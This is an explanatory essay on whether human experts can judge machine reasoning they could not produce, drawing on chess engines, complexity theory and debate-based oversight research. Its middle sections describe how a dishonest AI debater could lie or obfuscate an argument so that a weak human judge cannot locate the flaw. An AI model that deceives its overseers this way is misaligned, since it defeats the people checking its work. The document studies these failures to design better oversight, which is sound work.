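# Can human experts evaluate machine reasoning they could not have produced? Evidence from chess, mathematics and science

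## What it means to check a move you could not have found

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns the move it ranks as strongest. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a match by 3½ to 2½, and engines are now so much stronger that no human can compete with them on equal terms. Grandmasters use them to prepare openings and review finished games, so the best human players spend much of their working time judging a far stronger player's moves, which they would have missed themselves. Mathematicians and scientists have begun to face a similar task, as AI systems produce proofs and hypotheses. An expert in this position might have any of three different abilities: to tell whether a result is right, to tell why it is right, or to notice an error if there had been one.

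Some results are easy to check however hard they were to find. The aim in chess is checkmate, an attack on the king that it cannot escape. At the 1970 Chess Olympiad in Siegen, Wolfgang Unzicker, playing White against Ortvin Sarapu, moved his queen, the most powerful piece, to g8, right beside Sarapu's king. Sarapu could have taken the queen, but he resigned because checkmate would have followed.

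Sarapu's king stood on h8, a corner square with three neighbours. His own pawns occupied two of them, g7 and h7, and White's queen had just moved to the third, g8. The king could not take the queen because a white bishop on c4 guarded g8. Only a rook could capture the queen, and it would then block the king's last exit. White's knight then moves to f7 and attacks the king. Players call this a smothered mate because the king's own pieces surround it. A beginner who knows how the pieces move can confirm that the king has no free square, that no piece can block the attack because knights jump, and that no black piece can capture the knight on f7.

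Finding the queen move without help is much harder. A player has to consider giving up the queen, which loses the game in almost any other position, and has to see the knight move that comes after it. (Many club players would find this one, but mostly because somebody once showed them the pattern. A chess book described it as early as 1497.)

### A move with nothing to point at

Suppose now that an engine recommends a quieter move. Both sides have the same pieces, neither king is in danger, and the engine's first choice for White is to move a bishop back one square. It gives the move a score of +0.4, which means White is slightly better. A beginner has nothing to look for that would confirm the move is good, and a grandmaster may have very little.

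The difficulty comes from how an engine arrives at such a number. White has 20 possible moves at the start of a game and Black has 20 replies to each, so 400 positions can arise after one move by each side, and the count keeps multiplying. Programmers call this branching set of continuations a search tree. In an ordinary position no engine can follow every branch to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and gives each position it has reached there an evaluation, an estimate of who stands better. By convention, evaluations are measured in pawns, so +1 means that White's advantage is worth roughly one extra pawn, and a negative number means that Black is better. The engine then works backwards from these evaluations, assuming that each side always picks its best branch, and displays the resulting number for the current position.

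After Unzicker's queen move the tree had a single branch, with one legal reply and then mate. The tree after the bishop move is much larger. Pohl (2026), who tests engines against one another on his own machines, measured Stockfish 19, the current version of the strongest engine, at about 500,000 positions a second on a single processor thread, or about five million in ten seconds. A person looking at one position every second, without sleep, would need about 58 days to examine that many, and would still have only estimates.

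The claim that a position is "slightly better" for one side is a forecast about imperfect play, because with perfect play every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Databases called tablebases give the exact result for positions with very few pieces. In all other positions, the player has no known result to check the claim against.

Older engines evaluated positions with a weighted sum of factors that programmers had picked by hand, such as the number of pawns and the safety of the king. Anyone could read these sums, but checking them without the search did not help much. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who has written two books on engine play, explained why in a 2022 interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*. Many of the initial evaluations were wrong, and the engine's strength came from the search, which corrected them but was "way too deep" to explain anything.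 Neural networks have since replaced the hand-written sums. Sadler saw more to learn from in Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a larger network, which he estimated plays at the level of a strong International Master (the title below grandmaster) without looking ahead at all.

His own method for finding the reason for a move is laborious. He has engines play many games from the same position under varied conditions and looks for a pattern, such as one side having to exchange queens. He told The Gradient that engines bring out the key points of a position but "never the actual key point itself", which a human has to supply.

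### Four abilities under one word

"Evaluating" a move like this, a proof or a scientific result can mean at least four things. To *reproduce* a result is to arrive at it oneself, without being shown it. To *verify* it is to establish that it is correct by any method, including running a second program. To *explain* it is to say why it is correct. To *discriminate* is to accept correct results more often than incorrect ones that look equally plausible.

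A person can have one of these abilities without another. Someone who learned the rules last week could not have reproduced Unzicker's move but can verify it in a minute. Two moves before the end, Sarapu's knight stood on e6, between the white bishop and g8. It then captured a piece, which opened the line. If the knight were still on e6 and everything else were the same, the bishop would not guard g8 and the king could take the queen. A player who has learned the smothered mate as a fixed sequence (queen gives itself up, rook takes, knight mates) can explain the move but cannot discriminate between the two positions, because that player can give the same fluent explanation for both and it is true of only one.

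Conversely, a spectator who knows no chess, but knows which of two programs has the better record, can side with that program whenever the two disagree and will be right more often than not. This is a sort of discrimination, but it relies entirely on knowing which program chose the move, so it fails in the case that matters here, when the better program has made a mistake.

A post-hoc explanation is composed after the answer is known and says why it is right, while a faithful explanation describes what actually led the system to its answer. Sadler's rule about exchanging queens is post-hoc. It may be true of the position and useful to a player, even though the engine only compared numbers at the ends of its search tree.

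Discrimination is the hardest of these abilities to observe in ordinary work. Suppose that an engine's moves are correct 99 times in 100, and a grandmaster who reviews them approves every one. Her verdicts are right 99% of the time, but so are those of someone who approves every move without looking. Only the incorrect moves can distinguish expertise from blanket approval. A better engine makes fewer of them, so the grandmaster's agreement with it reveals less about her ability. The Gradient describes how the work of seconds, the strong players who help a competitor prepare for a match, has changed. They used to judge whether an engine's moves were good. Now they assume the moves are as close to optimal as anyone can tell, and their skill goes into turning them into something a human can remember and use.

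### The size of the gap

Chess has a standard measure of playing strength, the Elo rating, named after the physics professor Arpad Elo. It is a number calculated from results, and its use lies in the difference between two players' numbers. If a player's opponent has a rating *d* points higher, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A deficit of 400 points gives 1/11, or about 0.09.

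Magnus Carlsen led the International Chess Federation's December 2026 list with a rating of 2804, ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, both on 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). With a 12-point gap, the Elo formula gives Caruana an expected score of 0.48 against Carlsen, which is nearly even. CCRL, a group of testers that plays engines against one another, rates Stockfish at about 3650 on its main list. Carlsen's deficit is then 3650 − 2804 = 846 points. Since 10 to the power 846/400 is about 130, his expected score is 1/131, or 0.0076. Over two hundred games, that is about 1.5 points, equivalent to three draws and no wins.

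This calculation needs a large caution because the two ratings are on different scales. A rating summarises results within a pool of players who play each other. In Pohl's test, Stockfish 18 scored 45.8% over 3,000 games against Stockfish 19, and he lists the two versions 30 points apart, as the formula requires. The level of the whole list is a separate choice, which Pohl made by fixing Stockfish 19 at 3905. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because, he says, realistic human numbers have not existed in engine chess since the programs became superhuman. Without any change in either player, using 3905 instead of 3650 lowers Carlsen's expected score to 0.0018, less than a quarter of the first figure.

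Ratings differ just as widely on other lists. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gave the same program 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess that shuffle the starting position, and advised readers to compare several lists. Estimates of the gap between two versions also differ. The Stockfish project announced a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, while Pohl reported 30. Testers use different hardware, time limits and openings. Despite these differences, the ratings on all of these lists imply that the best human would score next to nothing against Stockfish.

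Even a large Elo gap measures only the ability to reproduce, meaning to find good moves alone at the board. It doesn't measure how well the weaker player could verify a move once shown it, or tell a good move from a plausible bad one. Sarapu missed the queen sacrifice until it was too late, but then saw without help that it worked.

### Why the question has left the chessboard

When chess engines were the only machines whose reasoning experts could not have produced, it mattered little whether experts could evaluate it, since a player who followed a bad move only lost a game. But AI systems now do parts of scientific work, including proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and judging the results. In mathematics, OpenAI has announced a machine result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In the 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem*, Carter, a computational biologist, asks whether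 people will give such systems the authority that chess players have given engines, which they trust for being plainly better even when the moves make no sense to them. Carter fears most that discoveries will go unused because no human institution can interpret them well enough to act on them.

The analogy with chess holds only partly. People trust engines because of an enormous record of games with undisputed results, played under fixed rules. A scientific claim has no equivalent of a game's result, and a new theory can change the terms in which people would judge it, as Carter also points out. But science has long used results that nobody can fully explain. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some 70 years while its mechanism remained partly unknown. Trials can verify that a drug works without explaining how, so a missing explanation does not by itself prevent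 people from judging a machine's result.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far that judgement reaches, though they do not all address the same ability. Theorems in complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation a problem requires, show that for some classes of problem a weak checker can verify answers it could never have found. These theorems concern idealised checkers, not human experts. Philosophical argument can settle what someone is entitled to believe on a machine's authority, but not how often that belief will be mistaken. The record of play in chess and Go covers real experts over many years, though mostly with machines that were right. Controlled experiments test discrimination most directly, because they can plant wrong answers among right ones and count how many are accepted, but they usually involve simpler tasks and less expert subjects. Case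 reports from mathematics and the natural sciences involve real experts and real problems, but they are biased because they omit errors that every expert accepted and nobody has since caught.

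## When checking is easier than finding

The number 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding them by trying the primes in order takes twenty-four attempts, ending at 89, while confirming that 89 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. The gap is much wider for larger numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but nobody has a practical method for recovering them from the product, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

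Complexity theorists call the pair of factors a certificate, meaning extra information, supplied with an answer, that lets a weaker checker confirm it. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have certificates that are short and quick to check. For example, if the question is "Does this number have a factor below 100?", the factor is the certificate. When the right answer is "no", the check must reject every supposed certificate. "Short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, where *n* is the number of symbols needed to write down the question. This is called polynomial growth. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually overtakes every fixed power.

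The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most complexity theorists believe that NP contains questions outside P, which would mean that checking is easier than finding for some problems, but nobody has proved it.

NP doesn't show that checking is easy in general, because it is defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even for these problems, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have a proof that is easy to check. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a form of short proof that would work for every unsolvable sudoku, on grids of any size. Many ordinary tasks take about as long to check as to do. Jason Wei's example, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is adding two 900-digit numbers. Other tasks take much longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison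 and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key, for example, makes it trivial to check a solution to a competition problem. A tablebase is an answer key for chess positions with only a few pieces.

### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), offers a counterexample to the slogan that checking is easier than finding. Anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every program, whether it halts.

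The example is persuasive largely because it compares two unequal tasks. The writer has to produce only one program of his own choosing, while the checker has to handle every program that anyone might submit. A reply in the comments illustrated this with a pile of sand. A customer who asks for a pile more than six inches high and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding better measuring instruments. Similarly, the checker can reject any program that does not obviously halt.

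Vanessa Kosoy argued more formally that, if the question is fixed, checking never requires more computation than finding, because a checker can always ignore the certificate and run the solver's own method. This is correct about computation, but it doesn't help a person who lacks the solver's abilities, such as a grandmaster, who can't run Stockfish's search in her head.

Rejecting whatever one cannot check is safe, but it also rules out good answers. A grandmaster who played only the engine moves she could confirm were good would reject many of the moves she needs an engine to find, such as a quiet bishop retreat. The policy also fails when a flawed answer seems to pass the check. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

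Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. He says that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. He also says that it is easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena than to invent the theory, and easier to test a quantum computer than to build one. In most of his examples, the checker can do more than read. Someone checking software can run it, ask for explanations and demand good tests, and he says that judging a machine-learning paper usually takes more data than the paper contains.

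Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), traces most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this point. He expects that research into his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator would usually reveal a defect he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice it when buying because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. A comment under the essay explains why NP is a poor guide to such cases. Choosing a fridge would be an NP problem only if the buyer had an exact test that only the best fridge for his long-term values would pass, and he has no idea how to write that test. Another comment reports the opposite experience, that a closer look at popular products mostly reveals clever ideas the buyer had missed.

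Neither Christiano nor Wentworth has measured how often checking is easy, and both use examples that suit their case. Christiano's come mostly from fields with experiments, tests or precise definitions, while Wentworth's come from purchases, where the buyer cannot say in advance what would count as a good answer. A chess engine's preference for a quiet move has something in common with both kinds of example, because the rules of chess are precise but there is no exact test for whether a move is "slightly better".

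Some hard checks become easier when someone else looks for errors. A reviewer may miss a security hole when reading a long program, but easily confirm it once another person points to the line. Counting the moves that must be checked in a forced mate shows how much work such a helper can save.

### The lines of a forced mate

Suppose White claims a mate in three, meaning that White can give checkmate on the third move whatever Black does. The sequence takes five half-moves, three by White and two by Black. If we assume for simplicity that each side has 30 legal moves in every position, someone who looks for the mate by trying every move for both sides has 30⁵ = 24.3 million lines to examine.

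Now suppose White supplies the moves. The certificate gives White's first move, one answer to each of Black's 30 replies, and a mating move for each of the 30 replies Black then has. Because White's moves are given, the checker only has to try all of Black's replies, which makes 30² = 900 lines. At one line a second, this takes 15 minutes, whereas the brute-force search would take 281 days.

Certifying that White has no mate in three is harder. The checker can be given Black's defences, but must still try every possible White move at each of three turns. With 30 possible moves per turn, that makes 30³ = 27,000 lines.

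A challenger reduces the work further. White's advocate proposes the first move, the challenger picks the Black reply that looks most troublesome, and they continue in turn. The judge reads one line of five half-moves and checks whether it ends in mate. If the mate is sound, the advocate can answer every reply. If one of Black's 930 possible replies (30 at the first turn and 900 at the second) refutes it, a good enough challenger will find that reply and play it.

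The savings depend on how long White takes to prove the point:

| White's claim | Lines to search by brute force | Lines when White's moves are supplied | Half-moves in a single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in two | 27,000 | 30 | 3 |
| Mate in three | 24.3 million | 900 | 5 |
| Mate in five | about 2 × 10¹³ | 810,000 | 9 |
| A gain that arrives after 40 Black replies | about 4 × 10¹¹⁹ | 30⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10⁵⁹ | 81 |

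The last row resembles the quiet bishop move, whose benefit may not appear for 40 moves. Its certificate exists mathematically and is vastly smaller than the full search, but no computer could store it. But a single line of 81 half-moves is about as long as an ordinary game of chess, and anyone who knows the rules can follow it and see how it ends.

These counts are too high for many real positions. A check often leaves only a few legal replies, and Unzicker's queen move left one. Different orders of moves can also lead to the same position. But even with only three sensible replies each time, a claim that spans 40 turns involves about 10¹⁹ lines, which is too many for a person to check.

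### What two debaters can prove to a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems with a procedure of this type. Two systems, each trained only to win, answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

Their argument for the procedure builds on NP. If one debater makes a single statement and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* that passes my check?", and these questions make up NP. If a second debater may answer, the form becomes "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, the check succeeds?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". A mate in three has this form: there is a White move such that for every Black reply there is a White move, and so on until the mate. When the number of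 turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debates cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the correct answer if the debaters play optimally.

A weak judge can settle a dispute about how many primes there are below one billion. Suppose Alice says there are 50,847,534 and Bob disagrees. Alice must then say how many are below 500 million, which commits her to a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half the same way, and after 30 rounds the range contains a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

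The judge does not need to read most of what the debaters write. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) treat a computation as a circuit of *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts the result or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which take three more. For about a million gates, the total is 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

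Debate depends on the debaters' ability to find and play refutations. In the mate in three, a judge who watches one line sees none of the other 899. That line is evidence about the others only if the challenger would have played a refutation had there been one. Irving and colleagues base the approach on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim fails if one debater is much stronger. Stockfish could beat a grandmaster from a slightly worse position, and a judge who looked only at the result would conclude that the position had been good. Two copies of the same engine are equally strong, but they may overlook the same defence.

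Board games suit the debate procedure unusually well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is already a debate about who wins, but that few problems come in that form. Irving and colleagues give the example of a Go move chosen by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human. A novice cannot judge the move directly, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play out the rest of the game and see which has the higher score.

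Even in chess, the method settles only some claims. The judge can check the claim that White can force a win by watching the debaters play out the position, but not the claim that White is slightly better, which is a forecast about imperfect play. If the position is a draw with best play, the debaters will draw it whether the engine rated it +0.4 or 0.0.

One debater is sometimes enough. The theorem IP = PSPACE, proved around 1990, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of any true claim in PSPACE by answering a series of partly random questions. The rules of chess are precise enough for this, although the checker would be testing algebra derived from the game and would learn nothing about the moves. The theorem no longer holds when some steps of the computation consult a black box, such as a person's judgement or a database, because the checker cannot turn the black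 box into algebra.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful, so they look for cases in which a single prover is enough even when the computation uses a black box. In one such case, the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the individual judgements are wrong, so the checker can test a sample. Suppose a conclusion is overturned only if more than 1% of the judgements are wrong. If that many are wrong, a random sample of 500 will miss all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The actual protocols are more involved, since the prover might also lie about which questions came up in the computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for all computations that use a black box, because in some of them the result depends on every answer.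 A forced mate likewise depends on every line. If only one of the 900 lines has a hole, a random sample of 100 has a one-in-nine chance of including it.

The judge also has to get the last step right. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference, but it may still involve objects the judge doesn't recognize. Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They leave it to experiments to determine whether human judges are good enough.

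### Flaws that neither debater can find

The debaters in the PSPACE theorem have unlimited computing power. Bob could say which half of Alice's prime count was wrong because he could count the primes himself. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what can happen when Bob can't do the count, and called it the obfuscated-argument problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that *N* is prime. To defend this claim, she could divide the numbers from 2 to the square root of *N* into ten intervals and claim that each contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Bob knows that one is false because the Miller–Rabin test, which is fast, shows that *N* is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and he can't tell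 which interval to challenge without finding one. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of picking the right interval. Alice then divides the chosen interval into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the right interval every time is one in a million, and the judge has seen every challenge to Alice fail.

In this example, the judge could ignore the argument and run the Miller–Rabin test too, but the example represents cases where the judge has no such shortcut. A grandmaster may be confident, and right, that a 40-move plan fails somewhere without being able to say at which move.

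*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a human could check one by one. Bob no longer has to find an error in an unstated part of the argument. He goes through the steps and names an incorrect one, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater can win in polynomial time even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. If human judgements are consistent, the number of them that the judge needs stays constant however long the argument becomes.

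The procedure can also handle questions on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must decide whether to exclude a particular study. She claims that a human reader would find a clear flaw in it with probability ¾. If Bob objects, several people read the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾. The procedure requires more human judgements when small errors in such probabilities can add up to a different conclusion.

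This approach requires a complete argument of manageable length. White can write out the 900 lines of the mate in three, but nobody can write out the 30⁴⁰ lines of a 40-move plan, so such a plan qualifies only if it has a shorter argument that people could follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that powerful AI systems may carry out computations for which no such argument exists. They also leave open what happens if human judgements on some questions are wrong in ways that random variation doesn't explain.

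Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, does not use the written-out argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, as before. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and no longer has to say which part is false. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. She gets a reward only if she is right, and its size depends on how far off Bob was. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

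Bob can give each of the ten interval claims a 10% chance of being false. If Alice doesn't know where the factor lies either, she will probably pick an interval that doesn't contain it, and Bob's figure is then off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick in the next round, it is off by at most 0.01, so obfuscation helps her very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot exploit on average, using only moderately more computation than she does, provided that she splits each claim into just a few parts. For *q* parts, the computation he needs includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, which is about a billion for ten parts.

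Bob can now defeat an honest Alice's good argument by being slightly pessimistic about each of its many parts. The theorem protects her only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most *ρε*, for some small number *ρ*. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* = 4. A proof with ten necessary steps has *ρ* = 10, because an error in any one step invalidates it.

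By this measure, a forced win in chess is about as unstable as an argument can be. It needs an answer to every Black reply, so with 30 replies *ρ* is 30. In the older kind of debate, with *q* parts at each of *d* levels, Bob needs about *q*^*d* debates to catch one lie by guessing. The new procedure gives a useful training signal after about *ρ*^*d*. With ten parts and six levels, the older kind takes about a million debates. The new procedure takes about 4,096 if *ρ* is 4, but also a million if *ρ* is 10, so it has no advantage when every part matters, as in the chess example. When Alice has only an unstable argument, the procedure rejects it even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might hand the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof assistant and keep debate for looser evidence.

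Their guarantee also holds only on average. It concerns what the two systems will learn to do when they train on these rewards, and the judge could still be wrong on any particular question.

An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem. The error came from the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected definition uses the separate probability of each part. Specialists wrote the original argument, which was about how to catch flawed arguments, and it had been public for some time when three researchers found and repaired the error. The three are listed as authors on the version dated July 2026.

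### Larger boards and real players

Complexity classes describe how the work grows as a problem gets bigger, so strictly speaking they don't apply to ordinary chess, which always has 64 squares. A large enough table could list the result of every position. Theorists therefore study generalised chess, played on a board of *n* by *n* squares with correspondingly more pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no method can decide all such positions in polynomial time. Nobody has found short certificates for these positions, and most theorists doubt that such certificates exist.

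Debate can also fail here, because a win on these boards may take exponentially many moves, so even a single line of play can be too long for the judge. If the rules limit games to a polynomial number of moves, the problem is in PSPACE, and the theorem of Irving and colleagues applies.

These worst-case results show that some positions are intractable, but not that a grandmaster will ever meet one. In many real positions, a player can justify a verdict with an argument much shorter than the game tree. Suppose that White has a pawn on the left edge of the board, three moves from promotion with nothing in its way, and that Black has only a king, six columns to the right. The king may have up to eight moves at each turn, so its next three turns contain as many as 512 lines. A player doesn't look at any of them, because the pawn needs three moves to promote and the king needs six to reach the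 pawn's column. We can't learn from theorems about *n* by *n* boards how many of an engine's moves have a short reason like this and how many can be justified only by searching the tree.

The theory can also make a task look easier than it is for a person. A polynomial-time judge can easily check 900 lines, but a human who checks each line with 99.9% reliability will get through all of them without a mistake only 41% of the time, and usually won't know whether they made one. Human errors are also unevenly spread. A player who undervalues a certain type of sacrifice will undervalue it in every line where it appears, so asking her to check twice won't help.

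## Knowing that a claim is right without knowing why

A grandmaster who can't check an engine's move may still have good grounds for playing it, much as she may have good grounds for accepting a doctor's diagnosis that she can't check. Philosophers who study when people are justified in believing what others tell them have mostly written about doctors, physicists and expert witnesses, but many of their arguments also apply to machines.

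### Belief on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding, and argues that these beliefs can be rational. If a patient has good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reasons to believe it herself, even if she could not follow the doctor's reasoning. Anyone who denies this has to call a large share of the beliefs in any complex society irrational, and has to accept that its members would become less rational as it discovered more.

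The patient's reasons for accepting the diagnosis show that the doctor knows what he is talking about, but they add nothing to the medical case for it. One person may trust another who trusts a third, but Hardwig says that the chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a layperson who thinks of an objection should let the expert decide whether it is any good, even if it still seems good to her after the expert dismisses it. She may refuse to defer if the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she may have to suspend judgement.

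Experts also depend on one another in this way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics article with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. He suggests that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows the result.

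A grandmaster who relies on an engine instead of a human expert has excellent reasons to believe that its move rests on a better search than hers. In the physics case, different people understood the detectors and the analysis, but nobody has looked through the five million positions that Stockfish examines in ten seconds. Hardwig proposed that a community can know something in order to preserve the link between knowing and understanding. His proposal fails here because no member of the community understands the engine's search. The grandmaster's knowledge therefore rests on trust, and its justification depends on her reasons for trusting the machine.

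### Five reasons to trust an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects to Hardwig's description of a novice's trust in experts as blind. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may have other reasons for thinking one expert is more credible than another. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

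He has in mind someone like a juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other. The grandmaster herself disagrees with the engine's choice of move and, unlike the juror, can study the question herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this method "extremely unpromising" for novices because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. The grandmaster is at a similar disadvantage against an engine whenever the point of its move is too deep for her to calculate.

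An engine can support its choice by showing the moves it predicts will follow. If they win a queen by force within a few moves, the grandmaster can check them herself and no longer has to defer, but she can't do this if they end fifteen moves later in a position the engine scores as slightly better (+0.4). Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a dispute goes, because an expert who rebuts every point probably knows more than an opponent who never manages a rebuttal. The grandmaster can try her own ideas on the board and watch the engine refute each one, but this mostly confirms what she already knew, that the engine is stronger. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, and an engine answers just as quickly when it is wrong.

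**Agreement.** Goldman uses probability to show when a second opinion counts. Let *H* be the claim that a move is best, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the endorsements of two experts. The evidence that both endorse it has the strength

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The first factor is the strength of *X*'s endorsement, and the second is what *Y* adds to it. If *X* is an engine that endorses 90% of the best moves and 30% of the others, the first factor is 3, which raises even odds to a probability of 75%. If *Y* is an equally good engine that errs independently, it multiplies the odds by 3 again, for a probability of 90%. If *Y* always copies *X*, the second factor is 1 and the probability stays at 75%. The second factor is also 1 if *Y* agrees with *X* only 80% of the time, as long as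 that rate is the same whether *X* is right or wrong.

A second source's agreement is useful evidence only if that source would have disagreed had the first been wrong. Grandmasters prepare with the same few engines and seldom catch their deeper mistakes, so even a hundred grandmasters approving a quiet move add little to the engine's own evaluation. A different engine can add more, though perhaps less than a fully independent one would. Stockfish's developers, for example, have trained its neural network on data from Leela Chess Zero, so the two programs may share some errors.

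A medical degree shows that examiners who knew the subject found the candidate competent. No human can examine Stockfish in this way. Its rating is calculated from the results of past games, not from an expert's assessment of its play.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An engine has no financial interest in its evaluations, although a company that announces its own system's discovery may have one. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly detect it. Engines have had such biases. For example, they have long tended to overrate the stronger side's chances against a fortress, a defensive setup that cannot be broken. A grandmaster who recognises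 the fortress can rightly overrule a program that would beat her in every game, but her knowledge helps only with weaknesses that people have already found.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check an expert's record in a subject they cannot judge, because some claims become easy to judge later. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, it takes no expertise to see who was checkmated in a chess game.

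The engine's record of wins is still evidence when no human can match it, but it supports a narrower claim than the grandmaster needs. It shows that the engine wins games, not that this move is best, and nothing that happens later will show whether the evaluation of +0.4 was correct. She also can't use the record to identify the engine's bad moves. She can get better evidence by keeping separate records for different types of position, as players in effect did with fortresses.

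### A proof nobody could read

Mathematics used to look like an exception to this, because any reader with enough training and patience could check a proof themselves. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that readers could not check in this way. It showed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border differ in colour, which Kempe had tried and failed to prove.

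The proof starts with the smallest map that needs five colours, assuming one exists. If this map had a country with only three neighbours, shrinking that country to a point would leave a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a colour for the missing country when it is restored. The original map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption, so the smallest five-colour map can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call a group of countries reducible if an argument of this general type rules it out.

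Appel and Haken drew up a list of groups of regions such that any smallest map that needs five colours must contain at least one of them. They then showed that every group on the list is reducible, meaning that it cannot appear in such a map. Kempe had thought four cases would be enough, but they needed more than a thousand and relied on a computer to work through them.

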